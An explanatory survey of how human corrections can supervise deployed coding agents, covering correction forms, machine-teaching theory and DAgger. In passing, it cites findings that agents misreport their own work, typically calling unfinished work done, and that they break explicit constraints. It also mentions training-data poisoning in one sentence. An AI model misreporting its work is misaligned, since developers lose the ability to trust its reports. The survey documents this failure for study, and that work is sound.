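# Human corrections as a supervision signal for deployed AI systems

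## What is a correction, and what is it supposed to change?

A correction is a person's response to a specific failure of a deployed AI system that indicates what the system should have done. A deployed system is one that people use for real work, not one still being tested. Developers have long paid people to judge a model's outputs before release. After release, users supply further judgements for free when they see the system fail during their own work and tell it, show it or force it to do otherwise. Most of the evidence about corrections comes from coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read files, edit code and run commands on a user's computer with limited supervision. A correction does not necessarily change what the system does on the next task.

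Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in an online shop's checkout page. The agent writes three short scripts to reproduce the bug, repairs the code and reports that it has finished, but leaves the scripts in the project folder. The developer types, "Delete your temporary files before you finish," and the agent deletes them. A week later, the developer asks the agent to move customer records from one database to another. Does the agent clean up this time without a reminder, and does it remove the right things?

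Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, notes that the models sometimes create files as a temporary scratchpad and that this can improve the results. It includes a sample instruction to remove these files at the end of a task. For one of its models, Anthropic also suggests an instruction to ask before deleting files and to leave unfamiliar ones alone, since they may be someone's unfinished work. Both instructions are sensible, but an agent that applies the first too broadly will violate the second.

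### Where a correction can go

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, usually on a fairly small set of examples. Some training uses a reward, a number that scores how good an output or a course of action is, and adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring ones more likely. A prompt is the text the model receives before it responds. It includes the user's request, the conversation so far and any instructions from the product's developer. A model working as an agent also has a harness, which consists of the instructions, tools, memory and checks that surround it.

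The developer's sentence about temporary files stays in the prompt for the rest of the session. It affects later sessions only if a person or program adds it to the weights through fine-tuning, or to the harness as a written rule or an automatic check.

The leftover scripts are an example of a failure mode, a group of failures that share one cause and that one good correction could in principle remove together. The cause is often hard to establish. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something a coding agent had done, and labelled symptom and cause separately. In 26.85% of the episodes, the conversation showed a failure but not its cause. An agent might leave scripts behind because it has no habit of cleaning up or because it lost track of which files it had made, and a correction that fixes the first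 problem may do little for the second.

Coverage is the share of a system's future failures that a set of corrections prevents. Suppose the agent would otherwise fail this developer 100 times next year, and 12 of those failures would be leftover files. A correction that prevents nine of the 12 has a coverage of 9%. Coverage has to be weighed against correction cost, the human time spent noticing, diagnosing, writing, checking and maintaining a correction. Typing the sentence took a few seconds, but somebody first had to look in the folder to notice the leftover files.

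A patch is a correction that affects only the corrected case and close copies of it, as when the agent now tidies up after bug fixes on the checkout page and nowhere else. Transfer is improvement, caused by a correction, on tasks other than the one corrected. It has occurred if the database task also ends with a clean folder and would not have done so without the correction. The second condition is needed because a newer model might have cleaned up anyway.

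### The forms a correction takes

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave a common account of what people's responses reveal about the behaviour they want. They wrote about robots, but the account does not depend on having a robot. It treats every response as a choice, often an unspoken one, from a set of options. Write $C$ for the options, $\psi(c)$ for the course of behaviour that option $c$ stands for, and $r$ for the reward that captures what the person wants. The probability of seeing the person choose $c$ is then

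$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. As $\beta$ grows, the formula hardens into a constraint: the chosen behaviour is worth at least as much as every behaviour the person passed over.

How much a response reveals therefore depends on the alternatives it was chosen over. In the paper's example, a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it. A person who compares two paths and picks the one that avoids the rug rules out every reward function under which walking over the rug is good. The choice gives no information about the destination, since both paths reach it. A full demonstration rules out more, because the demonstrator also passed over paths that never reach the destination. A push that changes the robot's path partway along gives evidence about the rug but not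 about the destination.

Applied to the temporary files, the common forms of correction look like this:

| Form | In the example | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | The developer records a complete, correct session, clean-up included | A whole course of action that the developer prefers to the alternatives | Which parts of it matter and which are accidents |
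| Edited output | The developer deletes the three scripts by hand | The edited folder is better than the one the agent left | The reason for the edit |
| Takeover | The developer stops the agent and finishes the job | Letting the agent continue was worse than stepping in | Whether the agent had made a mistake at all |
| Plain-language comment | "Delete your temporary files before you finish" | Which aspect of the behaviour was wrong | What counts as temporary, and how far the instruction reaches |
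| Rating | A click on "Dislike" | The session fell short of expectations | Which step was at fault, and what would have been better |
| Standing rule | "In every project, remove scripts you created yourself unless I ask for them" | The intended scope, in the user's own words | Exceptions the user did not think of |

A rating takes almost no effort to give, but someone has to work out later what it meant. In *Wink*, Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent at Meta whose users can mark its work with "Like" or "Dislike". The team had to study hundreds of sessions by hand to find out what the dislikes were about. A dislike alone barely meets the definition of a correction, since it indicates only that the user wanted something else. Jeon and colleagues propose reading a punishment as a comparison with what the person had expected to see, but the learner may never observe that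 expectation.

Takeovers are ambiguous in a different way. People interrupt an agent for several reasons, so a system that treated every interruption as proof of an error would often learn the wrong thing. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 human interruptions of Claude Code, its coding agent. In 32% of them, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, in 14% the user had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements.

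Edits are common, but most don't show why the person made them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between open-source developers and coding agents and tracked what happened to the agents' code. Developers deleted about 30% of the agents' lines before saving the work to the project's history. A deleted line may have been wrong or just no longer needed.

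A comment in words can address a feature that many instances of behaviour share. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 taxonomy, calls this descriptive feedback and distinguishes it from feedback on a particular instance. "Temporary files" is such a feature, so one short sentence about them can apply to cases the developer has never seen. A standing rule makes this broader scope explicit. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve one user over a long period, defines a standing rule as a long-term preference that settles a recurring decision and holds across the user's future tasks.

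Jeon and colleagues suggest that a learner could also draw conclusions from the form of feedback a person chooses. Somebody who switches a robot off, for example, has decided against correcting it or talking to it.

### One sentence, several rules

The scope problem shows up in a few lines of arithmetic. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats a correction as a local comparison between what the system did and an improved version of it, with the reward written as a weighted sum of features. For the checkout task, let the features be the number of the agent's own scratch files left behind, the number of the developer's files deleted, and the number of background programs left running. The agent's session scores (3, 0, 0) and the session the developer wanted scores (0, 0, 0). The constraint is

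$$w_1(0-3) + w_2(0-0) + w_3(0-0) \ge 0,$$

which reduces to $w_1 \le 0$. Leftover scratch files are not a good thing. About the other two weights the correction implies nothing, including whether deleting the developer's own files is bad.

Now the database task arrives. The agent writes a conversion script, which the developer will need again for the live data, and starts a test database in the background. The project also has a folder called "tmp", where the developer keeps a half-finished export. Several rules fit last week's sentence, and they now part ways:

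- *Delete those three scripts.* The agent has nothing left to do, and its new script stays where it is.
- *Delete every file you created that nobody asked for.* The conversion script disappears, and the developer has to ask for it again.
- *Delete anything that looks temporary.* The developer loses the export.
- *Leave the computer as you found it.* The agent also shuts down the test database.

On the checkout task, all four rules led to the removal of three scripts. By Bayes' rule, the correction multiplies the odds between any two candidate rules by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the developer's response. If two rules assign the same rewards to every option available in that session, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. The learner's prior inclination then determines which rule it follows a week later.

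The wording of a correction helps somewhat in working out what it covers. Jeon and colleagues discuss the instruction "Do not go into the water", which a robot could satisfy by standing still. A listener who considers what else the speaker might have said will reject that reading, because a person who wanted the robot to stand still would have asked for that. Similarly, "your temporary files" suggests that the developer's export isn't included, and "before you finish" sounds more like a standing instruction than a one-time request. Neither phrase settles whether the conversion script should survive, or whether the instruction applies in a colleague's project. Any system that stores corrections has to decide these questions somehow. *TellOnce* (2026), which turns corrections into rules for coding agents, doesn't activate a rule until its scope is resolved.

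### Ratings before release, and questions from the model

Before release, developers commonly show a rater two outputs, ask which is better, and train the model toward the preferred kind. Like a correction, this rating is a person's judgement of the model's behaviour, but the rater can only choose between the two outputs, and both may have the same fault, such as leaving scripts in the folder. Somebody who corrects a deployed agent can ask for behaviour the model has not produced. That person also has a job to finish and knows things about the project that a hired rater does not. However, corrections are a skewed sample, because users make them only when they notice a failure and think it worth mentioning. When a user says nothing, the model may have succeeded, or the user may have missed the failure or given up on correcting it.

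In active learning, the learner instead chooses what to ask. Jeon and colleagues propose requesting the type of feedback expected to yield the most information about the reward, optionally after subtracting the burden on the person. In their experiments, demonstrations were the best request early on, and comparisons were best later, for fine adjustment. *Ask Now, Use Later* has a version in which the agent may ask about a standing rule, though asking uses up some of the user's patience. Asking "Should I do this in every project?" would resolve much of the ambiguity in the temporary-files case.

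In practice, people seem to take most of the initiative. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic reports a higher share in its own data, and on the most complex tasks the agent asked more often than users interrupted. Either way, a person who corrects an AI system resembles a teacher, who knows the wanted behaviour and chooses what to show. In the theory of machine teaching, however, teachers can choose any example, whereas users can correct only the failures they encounter.

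### How often people correct agents, and about what

SWE-chat draws on more than 700 public code repositories whose developers opted in to logging. Baumann and colleagues had a language model use the conversation up to each user message to classify that message as a correction, a rejection ("undo that"), a failure report ("this still doesn't work") or no pushback. In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in about 46% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%, for a total of 50.2%.

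That count is generous because the class "correction" includes cases where people change the requirements halfway through and the agent has done nothing wrong, and because a failure report often gives no hint of what to do differently. The classifier chose the same class as human annotators for 67 of 100 test messages, and correctly identified whether there was pushback in 79. The sample is also skewed, since about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool, and sessions whose results the developer discards entirely may never enter the data.

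*PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counted sessions instead of turns. It searched 16,000 sessions, a quarter of them from SWE-chat and half from an assistant in internal use, for expressions such as "wrong", "failed", "fix", "redo" and "you missed". In 38.7% of the sessions with more than one user message, at least one message after the first contained such an error signal. This method counts ordinary requests to fix something and may miss politely worded objections. The two studies almost certainly aren't measuring the same thing, because the median multi-turn session in *PersonaForge* has ten user messages, and at SWE-chat's rate almost every session of that length would contain pushback.

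A stricter definition gives a much lower figure. Tang and colleagues had a language model extract episodes of breakdown from 20,574 sessions, then ran a second pass that discarded nearly half of them as unsupported by the conversation. For agents that run in a command-line window, they found 0.051 episodes per user turn, although roughly 70% of those sessions came from an early release of SWE-chat. This figure is probably too low, because one episode can include several complaints and the extraction was designed to miss cases rather than invent them. Corrections in the strict sense seem to occur somewhere between once in twenty turns and once in two, and likely much less often than once in two. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark built from SWE-chat sessions, takes a middle course by counting explicit corrections in full, giving less weight to sceptical questions and hints, and excluding new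 requests.

Tang and colleagues again provide the most careful evidence on what people object to. The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38.33% of episodes, misread what the developer meant in 26.95%, and misreported its own work in 22.58%, typically by saying that unfinished work was done. In 17.82%, the code was simply wrong. An episode can fall into more than one group. If the agent ignored the temporary-files sentence, that would count as breaking an explicit constraint, the largest group.

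PersonaForge has a different ranking, with loss of context far ahead at about 7,000 keyword matches, followed by a wrong approach (2,100), format errors (1,900), ignored instructions (714) and invented facts (316). Tang and colleagues, who had a model judge each episode as a whole, attributed only 4.30% to lost context. The keyword list explains at least part of the gap, because any correction containing "again" or "previous" counts as loss of context, even a plain "try again". Half of the PersonaForge sessions come from an assistant with broader uses than coding, which may also explain some of the difference, but the keyword ranking is weak evidence either way.

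In the same data, a session that contained a breakdown was followed by another with a breakdown in the same repository with probability 0.519, compared with 0.336 after a session without one. Each of the seven kinds of failure also tended to be followed by more of the same kind. Difficult projects alone would produce some of this pattern, and so would corrections that are lost when a session ends.

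## How few examples would a perfect teacher need?

Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher who knows the desired behaviour should choose examples for a learner. It reverses the usual machine learning problem of finding a model from data, because the teacher starts with the model and looks for data that will lead the learner to it. The chosen examples form a teaching set, and much of the theory concerns how small that set can be.

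A teacher who already knows the answer may still need examples to teach it. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, describe a geologist who knows exactly how to sort rocks but can't put that knowledge directly into students' minds, and so has to choose which rocks to show them. A developer who knows what a clean project folder looks like has much the same problem with a coding agent.

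### One cut-off, three ways to find it

Zhu and colleagues start with a learner that has to find a single number. In the leftover-files case, suppose an agent scores each file from 0 to 1 for how disposable it looks, and deletes those at or above a cut-off. The correct cut-off is 0.3, but the agent doesn't know this. It is a consistent learner, meaning it considers only cut-offs that agree with every example so far. The developer wants it to end up within 0.001 of the correct cut-off.

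If the examples are random files, each correctly labelled "keep" or "delete", the agent learns only that the cut-off lies between the highest-scoring "keep" and the lowest-scoring "delete". With $n$ files spread evenly over the range, the typical gap between neighbours is $1/n$, so the agent needs about 1,000 examples.

An agent that can choose its own questions does much better. It asks about a file that scores 0.5 and is told "delete", then about one at 0.25 and is told "keep", then about one at 0.375. Each answer halves the remaining range, and since $2^{10}$ is 1,024, about ten questions are enough.

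The developer, who knows the cut-off, needs only two examples, a file at 0.2995 labelled "keep" and a file at 0.3005 labelled "delete". Two would still be enough if the tolerance were a millionth. A label by itself can only halve the range, but here the choice of file also carries information, because only somebody who already knows the cut-off could have chosen those two.

### The teacher's problem

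In general form, Zhu and colleagues write the teacher's task as one optimisation wrapped around another:

$$\min_{D,\,\hat\theta}\ \text{TeachingRisk}(\hat\theta) + \eta\,\text{TeachingCost}(D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta = \text{MachineLearning}(D)$$

Here $D$ is the teaching set and $\hat\theta$ is the model the learner learns from it. The risk measures how far that model is from what the teacher wants, the cost measures how much it takes to provide the examples, and $\eta$ sets the weight of the cost relative to the risk. The constraint is the inner problem, in which the learner trains on $D$ to produce $\hat\theta$. The teacher can influence $\hat\theta$ only by choosing $D$. An attacker who plants bad training data solves the same problem with a harmful target.

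There are two other ways to pose it. A teacher can fix the acceptable error $\epsilon$ and look for the cheapest teaching set that achieves it,

$$\min_{D}\ \text{TeachingCost}(D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TeachingRisk}(\hat\theta) \le \epsilon,$$

or fix a budget $B$ and look for the best result it can buy,

$$\min_{D}\ \text{TeachingRisk}(\hat\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TeachingCost}(D) \le B,$$

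with $\hat\theta = \text{MachineLearning}(D)$ in both cases. People who correct deployed systems are usually in the second situation. They have a few minutes to spare, and the practical question is which corrections to spend them on. The cost need not be a count of examples, so it can stand for correction cost.

### Teaching dimension

The teaching dimension is the size of the smallest teaching set that singles out the target among all the candidates the learner considers. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define it for a whole class $C$ of candidate rules by taking the rule that is hardest to teach:

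$$\mathrm{TD}(C) = \max_{c \in C}\ \min_{T \in \mathcal{T}(c)} |T|$$

where $\mathcal{T}(c)$ contains every set of labelled examples that fits $c$ and no other rule in the class. This is the fixed-error problem with the error set to zero and the cost set to the number of examples. Goldman and Kearns require a teaching set to work on any consistent learner. Otherwise the two sides could agree beforehand that the seventh file stands for the seventh rule, and one example would always do.

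The four readings of "Delete your temporary files before you finish" form a class small enough to work out by hand. We assume the conversion script has an ordinary name and so doesn't look temporary.

| Rule | Three old scripts | Conversion script | Export in "tmp" | Test database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete those three scripts | remove | keep | keep | keep |
| Delete every file you created that nobody asked for | remove | remove | keep | keep |
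| Delete anything that looks temporary | remove | keep | remove | keep |
| Leave the computer as you found it | remove | remove | keep | remove |

The original correction, in the first column, eliminates none of the rules. The third and fourth rules can each be taught with one example, because only the third removes the export and only the fourth removes the test database. The second rule takes two examples. "Remove the conversion script" eliminates the first and third rules, and "keep the test database" eliminates the fourth. The first rule also takes two, "keep the conversion script" and "keep the export". The teaching dimension of the class is therefore 2.

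Some much larger classes need almost as few examples. One consists of rules that join several conditions with "and", such as "delete a file if you created it, nobody asked for it and the task is over". Goldman and Kearns prove that a rule with $r$ conditions takes $r + 1$ examples, provided the learner also has some irrelevant conditions in mind. For the rule above, the teacher first shows a file labelled "delete" that meets all three conditions and has none of the other features the agent might care about. The teacher then shows three files labelled "keep", each failing exactly one of the conditions. These four examples are enough even if the agent has ten thousand possible conditions in mind.

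A rule can take many examples to teach if the learner thinks it might have exceptions. Suppose the target is "never delete the developer's files", and for each of 200 folders the learner also considers the same rule with an exception that permits deletion in that folder. An example from one folder rules out only that folder's exception, so the teacher needs 200 examples, the highest teaching dimension possible for a class of 201 rules. If the learner never considered the rule without exceptions, one example would be enough to teach any of the others. Much of the difficulty also comes from requiring the learner to identify the rule exactly, since a learner that wrongly believed in one exception would misbehave in only one folder.

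Zhu and colleagues describe later versions of the theory in which teacher and learner share an order of preference among the rules, and the learner expects examples that rule out every rule ranked above the target. If "no exceptions" ranks first, it takes no examples, and each of the other 200 rules takes one. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect a few corrections to teach a large language model a lot, because the model has strong biases from its earlier training. A one-sentence correction may be enough if those biases already favour the intended rule, but otherwise it may fall far short.

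A learner can also draw conclusions from the fact that somebody chose the examples. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compares two ways to teach "even numbers". The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both fit the concept, and a random draw is equally likely to produce either. But only the second helps, because a beginner shown the first would probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2". According to *Pedagogical learning* (2017), well-chosen examples work best when the learner knows that a teacher chose them. Most learning algorithms ignore how the examples were chosen and treat them as a random sample.

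A user may also not need the learner to identify the exact rule. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) adapts the teaching dimension to learners that only have to produce valid outputs. It cites a proof that, for any countable collection of candidate languages, some generator needs at most one teaching example. This guarantees valid outputs, but not that the learner will ever produce the full range of them.

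### The same example teaches different learners different things

Everything so far depends on the teacher knowing how the learner works. Zhu and colleagues make the point with a straight line through the origin, $y = \theta x$. An ordinary learner finds the slope from a single honest point. Many learners, however, also pay a penalty for large slopes, which keeps them from overreacting to noise. For this method, ridge regression, the slope learned from one example is

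$$\hat\theta = \frac{xy}{x^2 + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Let the target slope be 3, the example $x = 2$ and the penalty 1. The honest label is 6, and it teaches a slope of $12/5 = 2.4$. To teach 3, the teacher has to overstate the label by $\lambda\theta^*/x$, where $\theta^*$ is the target slope. This comes to 1.5. The label 7.5 gives $15/5 = 3$ exactly.

A teacher who uses only honest labels needs 75 copies of the example to bring this learner within 0.01 of the target. Exaggerating the label is faster but riskier, because the right amount depends on $\lambda$. Given the label 7.5, a learner with no penalty would learn a slope of 3.75, and one with a penalty of 2 would learn 2.5. A user who writes "NEVER delete anything" to get through to a stubborn agent is similarly guessing how much the agent will discount the instruction.

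People who correct a large model seldom know anything comparable to $\lambda$. They don't know which other rules the model considers plausible, how strongly it favours them, or whether anyone will use the correction for training. *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) shows how many more examples a teacher can need without knowing which rules the learner is considering. Suppose the learner judges each file by one of 50 features, such as age, size or name, and the teacher doesn't know which one. For any single feature, the two files closest to the boundary would be enough. But the closest files differ from feature to feature, and the paper constructs a case in which the only teaching set that works for all 50 features is all 100 files.

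The teacher can recover most of the loss by quizzing the learner between examples. *Teaching a black-box learner* shows that a teacher who sees where the current model goes wrong needs at most roughly the ideal number of examples, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of cases and the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. But the teacher has to check the learner's answers on every possible case, which software can do if it has the right answers but a person correcting an agent between other tasks cannot.

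### Teachers who can't write down the target

Around the same time, a group at Microsoft Research used the term "machine teaching" for a different project. *A New Paradigm for Building Machine Learning Systems* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017) defines it as research that makes teachers more productive. The group cares about the human time needed to build and maintain a model, and wants subject experts to be able to teach one without knowing anything about learning algorithms.

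A teacher can do more than label examples. They can search for revealing cases, name features the learner should look at, state how concepts are related (tennis is a kind of sport), and break a hard concept into easier ones. These richer lessons take longer to give but can be worth the extra time. In *A Framework for Interactive Knowledge-Aided Machine Teaching* (Taneja, Sikka and Goel, 2022), teachers marked important words and approved synonyms. Each example took four to eight times as long as plain labelling, but the error fell more for the same total time, although both teachers in the study had co-written the paper.

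Simard and colleagues start from the observation that teachers can't state the target in full. People can recognise a recipe without knowing what procedure they follow, and if they did know, they could program it. Teachers also change their minds. In the paper's example, someone teaching a classifier to find gardening web pages first includes the pages of botanical gardens and later decides that they don't belong. With labels alone, the teacher has to relabel every such page, but if "botanical gardens" is a separate sub-concept, the teacher can exclude them all with one change.

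The theory of teaching dimension does not cover such changes, because it assumes a fixed target that is among the learner's candidates. In the four-rule table, none of the rules is quite what the developer wants. The developer will need the conversion script again, but would like the agent to clear away other leftovers in future. If the developer truthfully answers "keep the conversion script" and "keep the export", the only rule left is "delete those three scripts", so two accurate, well-chosen examples have produced a patch.

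Simard and colleagues propose a teaching loop that resembles correction after release. The teacher finds a case the system gets wrong and adds it to the training set. If the learner still can't handle the case, the teacher looks for a mistake in the labels or for something the learner can't perceive. For example, an agent that keeps no record of which files it created can't learn "delete only your own files" from any number of examples unless someone gives it that record. The classifiers Simard and colleagues wrote about needed special tools to accept features and sub-concepts. A language model accepts them in an ordinary sentence, and the phrase "files you created yourself" is already a feature.

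### Correcting only what goes wrong

Teaching only from the system's own mistakes can require the system to do damage first. In the four-example lesson above, an untidy agent will provide one example by leaving behind a file it should have deleted. The near misses show up as failures only if the agent deletes things it should have kept. A teacher who waits for those failures will lose files, while one who adds "but leave anything you didn't create" supplies one of the near misses without losing any.

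Even among the failures on display, some are much more informative than others. Dasgupta and Luby (2017), in *Learning from partial correction*, study an expert who looks at a batch of a learner's answers and either accepts them all or fixes one. Their main example is again a cut-off. Suppose an agent should delete all 100 files in a folder, with scores of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, but starts by deleting none and lowers its cut-off only as far as each correction forces it to. An expert who always fixes the most glaring mistake corrects the file at 1, then the one at 0.99, and after 50 corrections the agent still gets half the folder wrong. Correcting the file at 0.01 first would have fixed everything at once. Dasgupta and Luby also prove that, however badly the expert chooses, the number of rounds needed grows at worst in proportion to the batch size divided by the error the expert will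 tolerate, multiplied by a factor that grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate rules.

When people choose their own teaching examples, they choose clear cases. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a robot which everyday objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first arranged photographs along a ruler from least to most graspable, then showed the robot as few as they thought necessary. In theory, two photographs would have been enough, one from each side of the boundary between graspable and not graspable. On average people used about eight, and nobody started near the boundary. Twenty began with the most graspable object and six with the least. The robot only appeared to learn, so participants had no feedback that might have led them to stop earlier.

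Khan and colleagues argue that this can be sensible if the learner might be attending to the wrong feature. They model a learner that picks at random among all the rules that fit the examples, where each rule uses one feature. Two examples at the boundary leave almost no room for error on the right feature, but they also leave so few rules that use it that nearly all the surviving rules use wrong ones. If there are nine irrelevant features and the two examples differ by a typical amount on each, their formula gives an expected error of 50% after two boundary examples and about 44% after two extreme ones. The advantage is small, but it reverses the advice from the cut-off example. A large language model could attend to almost any feature of a situation, so it may well be right to correct a glaring failure first, and borderline cases may be more useful once the model has grasped what the correction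 is about.

Telling people how to teach also helps. In an experiment by Cakmak and Thomaz (2010), people who taught a robot without guidance fell short of the best strategy in several ways. They taught much faster once they were told the strategy, though they found some parts of it more intuitive than others.

### Learners that make mistakes in reasoning

A consistent learner is also assumed never to make a mistake when it checks whether a candidate rule fits an example. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026) drop this assumption in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, because both people and language models get such checks wrong, and their mistakes can vary when they repeat a check. If a learner discards every rule that seems to conflict with an example, one mistake can permanently eliminate the right rule. Telle and colleagues propose a prudent learner that keeps all the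 rules, counts how many examples each one appears to fit, and picks the rule with the highest count.

They work through a case with two rules that disagree on both of two examples. The learner misjudges each rule with probability 0.1 on the first example and 0.2 on the second. A teacher who ignores these errors might show only the second example. The learner settles on the right rule only if it judges both rules correctly, which happens with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. The first example alone gives $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. With both examples, the learner judges the right rule to fit more examples than the wrong one with probability 0.8928.

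That last gain depends on the learner being prudent. If the learner discards rules at the first apparent conflict, the right rule has to survive both checks, and the chance that it alone survives falls from 0.81 to about 0.71 with a second correct example. For the prudent learner, Telle and colleagues prove that extra examples never reduce the chance of success, as long as the error rates are below one half and don't depend on the rule. Small teaching sets lose some of their appeal under these conditions, because extra examples protect against slips.

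To see whether this applies to a language model, they tested GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, with its reasoning set to the minimum. The candidate rules were "multiples of 5" and the same for 7, 11, 13 and 17. For each divisor and each number up to 1,000, they first asked the model 20 times whether the number was divisible by the divisor, and recorded how often it was wrong. Then they used single numbers as teaching sets, each divisible by exactly one of the five divisors, and asked the model 100 times which one it was. Numbers on which the model had made few errors in the first test were reliable teaching examples, with failure rates that were often zero and always below 10%. A teacher who ignored those errors could pick numbers on which the model failed more than half the time, and in some cases every time.

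The model did much worse with teaching sets of two numbers, where it had to name the divisor of one number that does not divide the other. Telle and colleagues chose the pairs with the same two methods they had used for single numbers, but the failure rates rose from at most 2% to between 39% and 100%. For the pair 357 and 672, the answer is 17, because both numbers are multiples of 7 but only 357 is a multiple of 17. The model got it wrong all 100 times. The pair is enough to identify the rule, but inferring it took more reasoning than this model could do without working through the steps.

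The experiment tests a limited form of teaching, since the prompt lists the five candidates and the model only has to pick one. Telle and colleagues also deliberately used a weak model, because stronger ones make almost no mistakes about divisibility. A coding agent faces harder checks. Whether a file is one "nobody asked for" can depend on a remark the developer made an hour earlier, and the agent can misjudge this both while learning the rule and while following it. Telle and colleagues therefore distinguish teaching a learner to identify a rule from teaching it to use one. An agent may be able to repeat the developer's instruction word for word and still delete the wrong file.

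## How does a correction change a model's weights?

To fine-tune a model on a correction, developers choose some text, compute the probability the model assigns to it, and adjust the weights to raise or lower that probability. The result depends heavily on which text they choose. For example, to teach an agent to clean up its files, a developer could record complete sessions in which this is done well, or let the agent work and correct it where it leaves files behind. Corrections often work better than recordings when the task is long, for reasons identified in research on imitation learning, in which a system learns a task by copying an expert.

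### Why a model's own mistakes make good lessons

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a learner to predict the actions an expert took in a set of recorded situations. The recordings cover only situations the expert got into, so a learner that makes one mistake may end up in a situation they don't cover, where it is likely to make another.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes this happening in the video game Super Mario Bros. The expert, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The learner sometimes ended up right against an obstacle and got stuck, because no recording showed how to get away from one. More recordings didn't help, since they all showed the expert jumping early.

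Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the learner picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert encounters. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of the learner's policy and $J(\pi^*)$ that of the expert's, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The bound grows with the square of the task length because one mistake can spoil every step after it. For example, a coding agent might make a mistake at one step in 1,000 and never recover, so that every step from the mistake onward is wasted. On average, it would waste about 4.9 steps in a 100-step session and about 19 in a 200-step session, so doubling the length almost quadruples the waste. (The bound gives upper limits of 10 and 40.) If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

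### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects lessons from the situations the learner itself gets into. In the terms of machine learning, it trains on on-policy data. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task, and software records every situation it gets into. In early rounds the expert can take some of the steps, so that a poor learner doesn't spend the whole round stuck in one place.
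3. For each recorded situation, the expert states what they would have done there.
4. These answers join all the earlier data, and the learner trains again on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the policy that does best on a final check is the one to keep.

Under certain conditions, one of the resulting policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected over $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The last term stays constant as the task gets longer. For the coding agent above, with the same error rate and $u = 2$, the part that grows is 0.2 wasted steps in a 100-step session and 0.4 in a 200-step session.

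For the guarantee to hold, the number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to $uT$, and the learning method has to do almost as well, averaged over the rounds, as the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight. Ross and colleagues prove this second condition can be met only for a well-behaved class of error functions, which doesn't include those of large neural networks. Mistakes also have to be recoverable. If the agent deletes the only copy of the developer's half-finished export, no expert can bring it back, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the guarantee is no better than the one for behavioural cloning.

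In experiments, the method did well without meeting every condition. In a racing game whose track floats in space, a learner trained by behavioural cloning kept falling off the track however many laps the human expert recorded. With DAgger, the learner trained on about one lap of new data per round, and after 15 rounds it never fell off. The gain was smaller on a task closer to writing text, in which a program reads handwritten words letter by letter and uses each guess to help with the next. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%.

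Later theory has narrowed the gap between the two methods. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that the accumulated error of behavioural cloning can also grow linearly with task length when the learner trains with the logarithmic loss, the error measure language models normally train on. Their result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the learner uses one set of weights at every step, and that it can copy the expert exactly. Under those assumptions, no method that queries the expert during the learner's own attempts can do better in general. Foster and colleagues nevertheless think such methods probably have real advantages in practice that the usual assumptions are too coarse to capture.

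Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained two small models to fix bugs in real software, with a larger model as the teacher. In their version of DAgger, either the teacher or the student, chosen at random, acted on each turn of a session, and the teacher's share of turns fell over time. The teacher supplied its preferred action at every turn, including the student's. Both students solved more tasks on a standard test after DAgger than after imitating the teacher's successful sessions. The larger of the two students solved 7.7% of tasks before training, 23.4% after imitation and 29.8% after DAgger. For the smaller one, the figures were 11.2%, 22.9% and 27.3%.

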